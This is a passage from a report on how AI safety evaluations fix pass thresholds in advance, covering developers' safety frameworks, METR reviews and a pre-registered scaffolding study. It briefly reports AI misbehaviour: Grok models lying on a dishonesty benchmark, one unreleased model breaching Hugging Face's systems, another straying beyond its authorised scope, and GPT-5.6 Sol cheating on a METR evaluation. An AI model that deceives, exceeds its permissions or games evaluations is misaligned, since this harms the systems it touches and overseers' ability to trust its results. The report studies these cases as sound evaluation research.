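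Much of this guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers, in order, defining objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the tests, analysing the results and reporting them. NIST intends the practices to be voluntary. In July, the Network's guidance still linked to the initial draft.

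Other government guidance concentrates on disclosure. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks evaluators to share enough for others to interpret the results, judge the quality and limits of the evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. A careful report written after the run could serve all of these purposes. Readers who repeated the evaluation with the same settings would get the same verdict, even if the evaluator had picked those settings because they produced a pass.

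### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it has more force because signatories can use it to show that they meet their duties under the binding AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories that develop the most capable models to write a framework that describes and justifies their criteria for deciding whether a serious risk is acceptable. The criteria include a safety margin and measurable risk tiers defined at least partly by what a model can do.

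Because the criteria belong in a standing framework, they should normally exist before a new model's results do. A company can revise its framework but has to record what it changed and why.

Evaluators have to translate a risk tier into a pass threshold. Suppose a company's tier begins where a model "gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon". Evaluators must decide which test represents that help and which score would show it. If they decide after the run, they can tune the verdict without changing the framework.

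Applying each document to the invented evaluation with 299 harmful requests shows how they differ, although STREAM and the Network's guidance were written for capability tests. Suppose the evaluator planned a threshold of zero compliances, the model complied once, and the evaluator now wants to allow one.

| Document | What the evaluator has to do about the change | Who has to follow the document |
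|---|---|---|
| STREAM | State that the threshold came after the run, to earn full credit | Nobody |
| PREP-Eval | Document and justify a deviation from the registered plan | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| International Network's guidance | Nothing specific, since interpretation is out of scope | Nobody |
| EU Code | Record and explain the change if it alters the framework's criteria | Companies that signed |

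None of the four would automatically stop the evaluator from reporting a pass, but under PREP-Eval readers would have a dated plan showing that the model had failed the original test.

### Declaring the assumptions behind a test

An evaluator can give a reason for every setting and still rely on an unstated assumption about what the test shows. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations. They name several:

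- the developer has thought of all the important ways in which the model could cause harm
- the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real danger
- the testers have brought out the model's full abilities

Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. They argue that regulation that relies on evaluations should halt development if the results show unacceptable danger or if the assumptions lack adequate support.

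Barnett and Thiergart's proposal goes well beyond disclosure, as STREAM's laboratory example shows. The example's 60% threshold depends on the assumption that a model that fails an easy multiple-choice test could not help with difficult laboratory work. The fictional developer also admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most misuse would probably not involve. This candour helps the developer earn full credit under STREAM, but under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal a regulator could find the assumption too weak and stop the developer from continuing.

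The proposal puts the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the model. It also gives whoever judges the justifications wide discretion. If most assumptions are hard to justify today, a strict regulator would halt nearly all frontier development, while a lenient one might accept any well-written defence. Published criteria for an adequate justification would limit this discretion.

Developers need to date their reasons for assumptions as much as their reasons for thresholds. A developer whose model scores 63% may argue, after seeing the result, that the score means little because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. That may be true, but the developer would have had no reason to raise it if the model had scored 50%.

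### An empty field for 635 benchmarks

Few people have measured how often AI evaluators fix their choices in advance. The largest count comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which combined public records of AI evaluations into one database. By June 2026, 30 organisations had contributed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Software checks how many of 28 information fields are filled in for each benchmark, and the median benchmark had about three (10.7%).

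One of the fields is for a link to a pre-registration. An appendix gives its completion rate as 0.0%, so none of the 635 benchmarks had a link (a single one would have appeared as 0.2%).

The zero doesn't mean that nobody wrote a plan, because Reuel and colleagues designed the database around information that evaluators are likely to publish with their results. They leave pre-run commitments to separate pre-registration systems, since they think requiring unpublished information would discourage people from using the cards. They hope to link the cards to PREP-Eval, which Reuel also co-wrote, once pre-registration systems are running.

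The field names suggest another reason for the zero. The fields filled for every benchmark came from an outside store of results. The pre-registration field belongs to Evaluation Cards itself, as does the only other field reported at 0.0%, which records whether a benchmark is still maintained. Reuel and colleagues explain that their software does not fill the maintenance field and that they rely on developers to volunteer the information. The same may be true of pre-registrations. The completion rate is also calculated per benchmark, so it could miss a plan that a developer registered for testing a particular model.

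Someone looking up a benchmark in this database would therefore find no plan to compare with the results. The count doesn't measure how many evaluators wrote a plan and kept it elsewhere.

The database provides firmer evidence about how evaluators report their runs. Reuel and colleagues checked for two basic settings, temperature and maximum answer length, and for two more in tests of AI agents. At least one of the settings they checked for was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outside parties reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers reported none.

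These gaps would weaken pre-registration even if every evaluator adopted it. If the plan specifies a temperature of zero and the report doesn't mention the temperature, the reader can't tell whether the evaluator followed the plan.

Scores for the same model also differ widely. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. In 181 cases, more than one organisation reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, and in 94 of them the results differed by more than 5%, the warning level Reuel and colleagues use. Some of these differences may come from comparing results from different tests, because the software that links different names for the same benchmark was right only 77.4% of the time in a check of 200 benchmark names.

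The database also omits results that nobody contributed or collected. It covers AI evaluation in general, and many of its benchmarks measure capabilities not directly related to safety.

Carro and colleagues found similar gaps in recent reports from some of the largest developers. The reports contained very little about why the developers had chosen particular benchmarks, or whether they had run others and left them out. The most common justification for a benchmark was its popularity. Carro and colleagues give no count, so their findings support the general pattern but don't show how common each omission is.

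### Three decision rules in 29 case studies

Singapore runs an assurance sandbox in which specialist firms test other companies' AI products. Cüneyt Öztürk, the developer of PRML, read 29 case studies from the sandbox and reported that he could recover the decision rule, which turns results into a verdict, in only three.

Öztürk has an interest in this result, because PRML is meant to solve the problem of missing decision rules. Another reader might also get a different count. If a case study stated that "95% of answers had to be accurate" without explaining how the testers judged accuracy, careful readers could disagree about whether the rule is recoverable. Having a second person classify the case studies without knowing Öztürk's answers would address both concerns.

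Even an accurate count would cover only what the companies published. A case study is partly promotional, and the full rule may appear in a private test plan. But a private plan is little help to members of the public who want to know whether a product passed under a rule set in advance.

### The objection from cost

Experts in a consensus exercise on evaluation practice reportedly objected to externally verifiable checks before a run as too burdensome. The standards reflect some of this concern. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid demanding significantly more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves, and the International Network's guidance notes that outside evaluators often have limited resources.

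One reply is that many evaluators already do the part that takes the most work. The assurance firm that criticised PRML told Öztürk that its own assessment plans fix the criteria before testing. Carro and colleagues suggest that PREP-Eval could supply the requirements for an evaluation contract. If the client and the evaluator have already agreed on the items, scoring rule and threshold, registering that agreement as a plan takes little extra work, and timestamping it costs almost nothing.

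The reply depends on such contracts being common, and one firm's account is not enough to show that they are. It also applies mainly to outside assessments, because a developer that tests its own model has no client to insist on a contract.

A private contract also does not protect outsiders if the client and the evaluator agree to relax the threshold after a failure. An external check could expose that change.

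The objection is stronger for checks that people have to carry out. An independent reviewer has to understand the test, read its items confidentially and question the threshold before the run begins, which takes time that developers often don't allow. McCaslin and colleagues point out that testers have sometimes had only days or hours before a model's release to interpret the results. A review of the plan would have to start well before that.

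Fixing the method too early can also make a test of dangerous capabilities less accurate. Evaluators often need several attempts to find prompts that bring out a model's full abilities, so committing to the first prompt could make a dangerous model look harmless. They can avoid this by developing prompts on a separate set of items, then registering the final version and a record of what they tried before the main run. They can still fix the threshold before they start developing prompts.

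Leaving choices open also means the evaluator needs a larger test for the same protection against a false pass. The extra requests may cost a few dollars for a short automated test, but they cost much more if human experts have to grade every answer. Carro and colleagues add that a plan helps evaluators find problems before they pay for data.

Depositing a dated plan with a third party takes little enough work to expect of almost any evaluation that supports a safety claim. Independent review before the run takes more work and makes more sense where a false pass could cause serious harm. A developer that releases several models a year could reduce the work of review by having the thresholds in its safety framework examined once and then applying them to each model.

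## Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Developers write these frameworks before testing most of the models covered, so they could use them to fix pass thresholds in advance. But most frameworks state thresholds only in words, which staff later turn into tests, scores and decisions.

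### From a sentence to a release decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its first threshold covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. To get from that sentence to a decision about a model, people at Anthropic have to settle four things:

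1. They decide what the words mean. "Significantly help" could cover saving someone a week of reading, or only supplying a complete set of working instructions.
2. They choose the tests that represent the danger and the scores that would show it. The policy lists neither, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations.
3. They judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, often from results that point in different directions.
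4. They judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make the final decision.

The invented evaluation with 299 harmful requests could be part of such a chain. Suppose a company's framework bars the release of any model that "readily complies with harmful requests". Without departing from that wording, staff could take "readily" to mean a compliance rate of 1% or 5%. If the model complied once, they could also still release it on the grounds that a separate filter would catch most harmful answers.

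Anthropic's policy sets more numerical requirements for procedure than numerical thresholds for danger. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and the company must show the unredacted version to at least 200 employees. Someone with no knowledge of biology could check whether the company followed each of these rules.

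### Five questions for four developers

OpenAI's equivalent is the *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
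|---|---|---|
| Is the threshold numeric? | Mostly worded, with one threshold based on a doubling of progress | Worded |
| Did it exist before the model was tested? | The wording did, but the tests and scores need not | The wording did, but the tests and scores need not |
| Does the company give reasons? | Yes, including for most revisions | Yes, with five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track |
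| Who may change it? | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Does the company log changes? | Yes, in a changelog | Yes, in an appendix |

Anthropic's board also has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. But Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its framework by the day it takes effect, so critics may have no time to object. In 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

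Google DeepMind also states its thresholds in words and calls them Critical Capability Levels. In its first framework, from 2024, it promised "early warning evaluations" with a specific pass condition for each, but it did not include the conditions in the framework.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, did publish numbers. Under its framework of August 2025, it would deploy a model only if the model lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict answers they give in neutral conditions. It also set a limit of one answer in 20 for restricted requests on subjects such as biological weapons. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1.

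Both models passed, Grok 4.1 by one percentage point. With 1,000 independent items, chance could move a score near 50% by about three points either way, so the result hardly distinguishes Grok 4.1 from a model at the limit. Readers can check a score against the 50% limit, but doing so doesn't show why lying 49% of the time is acceptable.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework appeared to require the company, without exception, to delay training or deploying a model if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable.

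Anthropic (2026) replaced this with version 3.0 on 24 February. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

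Under the current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. The policy requires no delay in the case between these, where some competitors are close behind and careless. That is the case that worried Anthropic, and the company says it would still strongly consider pausing.

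Both promises depend on knowing what rivals are building in private. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether either situation applies.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, listed version 3 among his complaints against the company. Calvin argues that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when a developer cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including strictly filtering biological content and delaying its Mythos model. Other critics object that if the pledge had always depended on what competitors did, Anthropic could have written that into the earlier policy.

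The collective action argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the pledge. The difference by 2026 was that its models were closer to the thresholds. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Anthropic gave its reasons for the change publicly, and the timing doesn't show that the approaching threshold caused it. But if a developer can replace a rule when it is about to constrain it, the rule gives outsiders less assurance than its wording suggests.

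### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI used its discretion to be stricter in 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, it reported that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still called the evidence preliminary.

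On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation, the company's first at that level. OpenAI described a model that, with suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems with little human direction.

OpenAI had published the Critical level and its consequences 16 months earlier, so outsiders can verify that it did not invent the category for Astra. They have much less information to check how OpenAI got from test results to a "Critical" rating. OpenAI's description of Astra leaves room for judgement about how many systems count as "many" and how good their defences must be.

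The company acted when it could not rule out the danger. That was a choice about the burden of proof, and such choices can determine whether a model passes. In the invented evaluation, a model that complies once has an observed rate of 0.3%, below the 1% limit, but an upper bound of 1.6%, above it. If a framework doesn't specify which figure counts, a company can choose after seeing both.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The September designation still used the existing level.

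The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to check against a published standard. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a problem of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Decoder's summary, the Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model could stray from its instructions without reaching a new level in any of these categories.

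OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer because it has a risk tier for loss of control. But the reported reason describes behaviour rather than a missed score, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had set a limit on straying beforehand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company tests alignment and monitors models before and after release, appeared on 18 November, seven weeks after the reports.

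Holding back a model costs a developer money, so there is little reason to suspect that OpenAI tuned this result to please investors. But OpenAI had set no pass mark in advance, so it could also have released the model, and outsiders could not have checked that decision against one.

### When has AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic has one danger threshold with a number at its centre. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring other dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. For the second route, two things must hold:

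- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the trend, if it continued, would probably lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms together multiply the effective scale of AI development by nine in a normal year. At double the rate, they would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

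This looks far more exact than "significantly help", but the result can differ severalfold depending on what is measured. Version 3.0's wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, until Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's most capable internal model later estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR, which investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, put the actual rate of progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may be badly inflated, but even a quarter of it would be more than a doubling.

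METR's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and Anthropic's policy does not specify how to apply its threshold of two to such a range. If the best estimate has to reach two, Anthropic is just short. If the evidence has to show that the true figure is at least two, Anthropic is well short. If failing to rule out a doubling is enough, as it was for OpenAI in August, Anthropic has met the threshold.

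The choice of baseline also affects the result. METR compared recent progress with the period before October 2025, while the policy calls for a baseline without significant help from AI. If AI had already sped up progress by 25% in that earlier period, the current rate would be about 2.4 times the rate without AI.

The choice of models can change a result, just as the choice of items can. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He argues that adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that view untenable. Adding them also raised the estimate from about 1.7 in one of the company's recent model reports to 1.9. Only Anthropic and the outsiders it gives access to can see the unreleased models' results.

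Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July. Under the new wording, AI would not cross the threshold if it greatly sped up research while other obstacles slowed research down, leaving the overall pace constant. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace would not show. The change also makes the threshold harder to meet, and it came a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed.

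METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that from her reading of METR's report and the policy, the models seemed to have crossed the threshold.

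Before METR published its review on 5 November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a new filing on 10 November announced that Anthropic had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A report dated 9 November had concluded, with stated uncertainty, that the newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

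Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. The policy covers both because it counts progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. Relying on expectations can lead to earlier safeguards, as it may have done here. But two honest readers of the same data could also reach opposite conclusions, and a company could wait for more evidence without breaking the rule.

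Outsiders can check only part of this, because some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk are redacted. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to accelerate. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

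If a Risk Report covers a model that meets the threshold and the public version is heavily redacted, an external review becomes compulsory. Meeting the threshold can also activate the promises about competitors, but it does not by itself stop development. On 30 November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported stronger steps by Anthropic, which had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's steps as voluntary.

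### The dispute over discretion

Anthropic once relied more on fixed tests. Its 2023 policy treated a 50% success rate on a set of tasks as an early sign that a model could replicate itself. The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective computing power, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous.

The company dropped its prespecified evaluations in October 2024 and has since required a reasoned case that a model is far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also thought the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be. In its view, weighing all the evidence together gives decision-makers a fuller picture than any single score.

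OpenAI's results show how quickly models can improve on a test. On capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into practice systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). A company that had tied its policy to this test would soon have needed a harder one.

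The same figures can support critics who want each worded threshold to have a corresponding test score, set low enough to leave a margin for weak testing and for progress before the next test. Suppose a developer regarded 80% on those exercises as dangerous. A margin equal to the 49-point jump would put the warning threshold at 31%, so GPT-5 would have scored just below it and the next model far above it. Without a margin, neither model would have reached the threshold.

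A developer that cannot settle on a single threshold could fix separate rule-out and rule-in thresholds, and use discretion only for scores between them.

Anthropic's record in the first year of its framework gives the critics some support. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk minimal in each case, then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, as Anthropic argued, but the changes also brought the rules closer to what the company was already doing.

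One of Anthropic's more recent goals shows that a developer can fix a criterion even for unfinished research. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the goal, which dates from February 2026. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system that finds at least as many serious ways around its chemical and biological safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic declared the goal met in October, after comparing the system with bounties that ran from April to September. Readers can compare the result with the original wording, although Anthropic itself judged which findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

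Evidence that arrives after a threshold is fixed matters most when it reveals an unexpected danger, and a numeric rule need not prevent a developer from acting on it. A framework could let staff make a verdict stricter at any time but require outside approval to make it more lenient. A company that wanted to excuse a model that exceeded the threshold would then have to convince someone with less to gain. OpenAI could still have held back GPT-6.1 Astra under such a rule.

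Both companies expect to revise their rules further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest available equivalent to an IQ score.

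Perplexity is easy to calculate and fix in advance if everyone uses the same text. But it measures general ability, and OpenAI acknowledges that such scores do not guarantee that people can control a model. OpenAI's first proposed safeguard is for developers to show that they can monitor their systems well enough, and someone would still have to decide what standard of monitoring is sufficient.

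## Fixing choices when the scope is not known in advance

Evaluators can fix only the choices they have thought of, and some of those choices turn out to be mistakes. Forbidding every later change would make evaluators report results they know to be meaningless, but allowing any change with a good reason would leave them free to tune the results. Gringras faced both problems in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a publicly registered study with a log of deviations.

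### Four benchmarks and three harnesses

Gringras asked whether models that score well in plain chat still score well inside a harness. The study covered six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, in the versions available in February 2026. Its four benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and whether models refuse the right requests.

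Each model answered the items directly and through three harnesses. One harness makes the model reason in steps, and another has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third splits a question into parts, has separate copies of the model answer them, and combines the results. The analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

| Harness | Answers scored as safe | Change in points, calculated before rounding (95% interval) |
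|---|---|---|
| None | 75.9% | |
| Reasoning in steps | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Added critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Question split into parts | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Before the run, Gringras registered a margin of two points, the smallest difference judged likely to affect a decision about deployment. The changes of 0.8 points are statistically significant but well inside this margin. Without a registered margin, Gringras could plausibly have presented them as evidence of harm or dismissed them as negligible.

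Even with the margin set, researchers must still choose which results to average. The critic lowered the bias score by about 7.6 points and raised the truthfulness score by about 4.1, but neither change is visible in the small average. Splitting questions made Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

The splitting harness usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing on the parts. Gringras therefore ran another experiment that gave five models the same items as both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The open-ended format raised the safety score by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy, but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 9.2 points. Software read off the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences reflect both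 the format and the scoring method.

The scoring rule mattered as much. A simpler scorer that looks for keywords typical of refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. On one set of requests, it flagged harmful information in 39.3% of the harness's intermediate answers, while the language-model judge flagged it in 4.4%. For DeepSeek V3.2 on borderline requests, it turned a rise of 3.6 points into a fall of 14.2 points.

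### What changed after registration

The registration specified a language-model judge, but an earlier version of the paper used the keyword scorer instead. Gringras later returned to the registered judge, and that deviation is now listed as resolved in the log, along with three others. The registered judge had still been usable, so a stricter rule should have prevented the switch to the keyword scorer.

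To measure sycophancy, Gringras had registered 500 questions from a collection written by an earlier Claude model, then realised that they tested factual knowledge about AI, such as whether a model uses a particular component. Under a complete ban on changes, Gringras would have had to report knowledge of AI as resistance to sycophancy. Gringras instead registered an addendum with 500 new items, in which a user expresses an opinion before asking for the model's, and kept the old items as a comparison.

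The new items were selected with a fixed random seed from the sycophancy section of the same collection, which left less freedom than writing items from scratch. To judge such an addendum, readers also need its date and a list of the results its author had already seen.

The change of statistical model is harder to assess. The registered model gave each item its own baseline because every item appeared many times. Gringras replaced it with a simpler regression that accounts for repeated items when calculating uncertainty. The diagnostics from the registered model are unavailable, so readers can't tell whether it failed or gave a less convenient answer.

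The replacement probably matters little for a fall of 7.3 points. It could matter for the changes of 0.8 points, which are no longer significant if Opus 4.6 is left out, a check Gringras ran because Opus had also helped build the testing software. A stricter rule would have required the output of both statistical models, or a saved record of the failure.

The log also contains a plain mistake. The plan allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) inside harnesses, but the software cut them off at 1,024. Rules about justification don't prevent such errors, but a program that compares the settings with the plan before the run could have caught this one.

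Gringras separately registered a follow-up on 300 bias items and 300 truthfulness items. It tested whether instructions inside a harness, such as telling the model to look hard for bias, change the model's answers. The strongest instructions lowered accuracy on the bias items in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. An earlier version of the paper described the sample as fresh, but all 600 items had appeared in the main study. The results include failed calls and unreadable answers, although the protocol excluded them, and Gringras did not apply the registered tests. The current version presents the results as descriptive.

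Some figures changed between an early online post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, and the October 2026 paper. The format gap for bias fell from 16.2 points to 4.8. The open-ended score stayed at 99.2%, so the change came from the multiple-choice score. The post described the format experiment as pre-registered and confirmatory, with 18 checks and no failures. The paper calls it exploratory and reports that there is no independent, dated evidence that the criteria for the scoring audit came first.

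Gringras also removed about 2,700 answers after the post. Most were answers on sycophancy from an older version of Gemini, which had been used by mistake. When the question was asked directly, 6.0% of these answers resisted the user's opinion, the lowest score of any model, so removing them raised the average from 29.2% to 33.8%. An evaluator has to exclude answers from the wrong model, but should check every model's identity in the same way, because a high score from the wrong model could easily go unnoticed.

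One rule would have settled most of these changes. If the registered choice is still feasible and measures what it was meant to, the evaluator should carry it out and report the result, alongside any alternative they now prefer. This would have kept the judge and the follow-up's tests in place while allowing the new sycophancy items.

### Why a plan goes out of date

A benchmark can become so easy that nearly every new model scores close to 100%, and it then no longer distinguishes between them. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated. A developer who had tied a threshold to this benchmark would have needed a harder test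 within 14 months.

Evaluators also find faulty items after publishing results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. In a test for dangerous capabilities, faults like these would make a model look safer than it is. But OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, so the audit was unlikely to find checks that accept wrong solutions.

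Settings fixed in a plan may not work with new models or other harnesses. Gringras had fixed the temperature at zero, but users cannot set the temperature of GPT-5.2. In a small trial with another harness, the benchmark's standing instructions prevented the harness from working in any of the ten cases.

Evaluators also overlook settings that seem too minor to fix in advance. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* reports that American, British and Singaporean government testers ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the differences to how their software parsed the answers and limited their length.

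Unexpected behaviour is harder to plan for. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, for example, left METR without a robust estimate. Anthropic writes that designing scenarios to test whether models act against their developers' wishes involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", more than any single team can explore. A plan for such a test therefore covers a small part of what a model might do.

New threats can make the whole test too narrow, however carefully the evaluator fixed the threshold. The hypothetical evaluation with 299 harmful requests measures what a model tells people. It gives no information about whether a software agent would break into another company's systems during a task.

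### Procedures, if-then rules and dated versions

An evaluator who can't fix a value in advance can often fix the procedure that produces it. For the 299 requests, the plan could require a 95% upper bound on the compliance rate below 1%, instead of setting a maximum number of compliances. If 50 requests were unusable and the model refused the other 249, the bound would be 1.2%. The model would not pass until the evaluator had tested enough replacements to bring the bound below 1%, and the evaluator would not have to choose a new threshold.

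Gringras used software that took the last valid multiple-choice answer in each response, because Llama 4 tends to discuss several options before choosing. On the bias items in one condition, this procedure raised Llama 4's accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%. Gringras applied it to every model, so there was no need to decide case by case which answer Llama 4 meant. The researcher still chooses the procedure, however, and Bernstein and colleagues showed that this can leave a lot of freedom.

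Evaluators can use if-then rules for events that they can foresee but whose timing they can't predict. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes gates at each stage of AI development, with measurable triggers and a predetermined response to each. The paper also provides a registered protocol for testing the gates, and keeps the testing separate from the design of the gates to avoid "post-hoc threshold tuning".

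For the 299 requests, one rule could require the evaluator to discard all the judge's marks and use a substitute named in advance if more than 5% of the judge's output is unreadable. Someone still has to decide whether a rule's trigger has occurred, which is easy for a percentage and harder for "a serious fault in the harness". The rules also cover only events their author thought of, so a final rule could send anything unlisted to an outside reviewer who hasn't seen the results.

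Corrected benchmarks need version numbers and dates. Where the old answers still exist, evaluators can publish scores under both versions side by side, so readers can see how much of a change in score comes from the correction. The plan must also name the version used for the verdict, such as the latest one available on the day the developer freezes the model.

### Deciding without seeing the results

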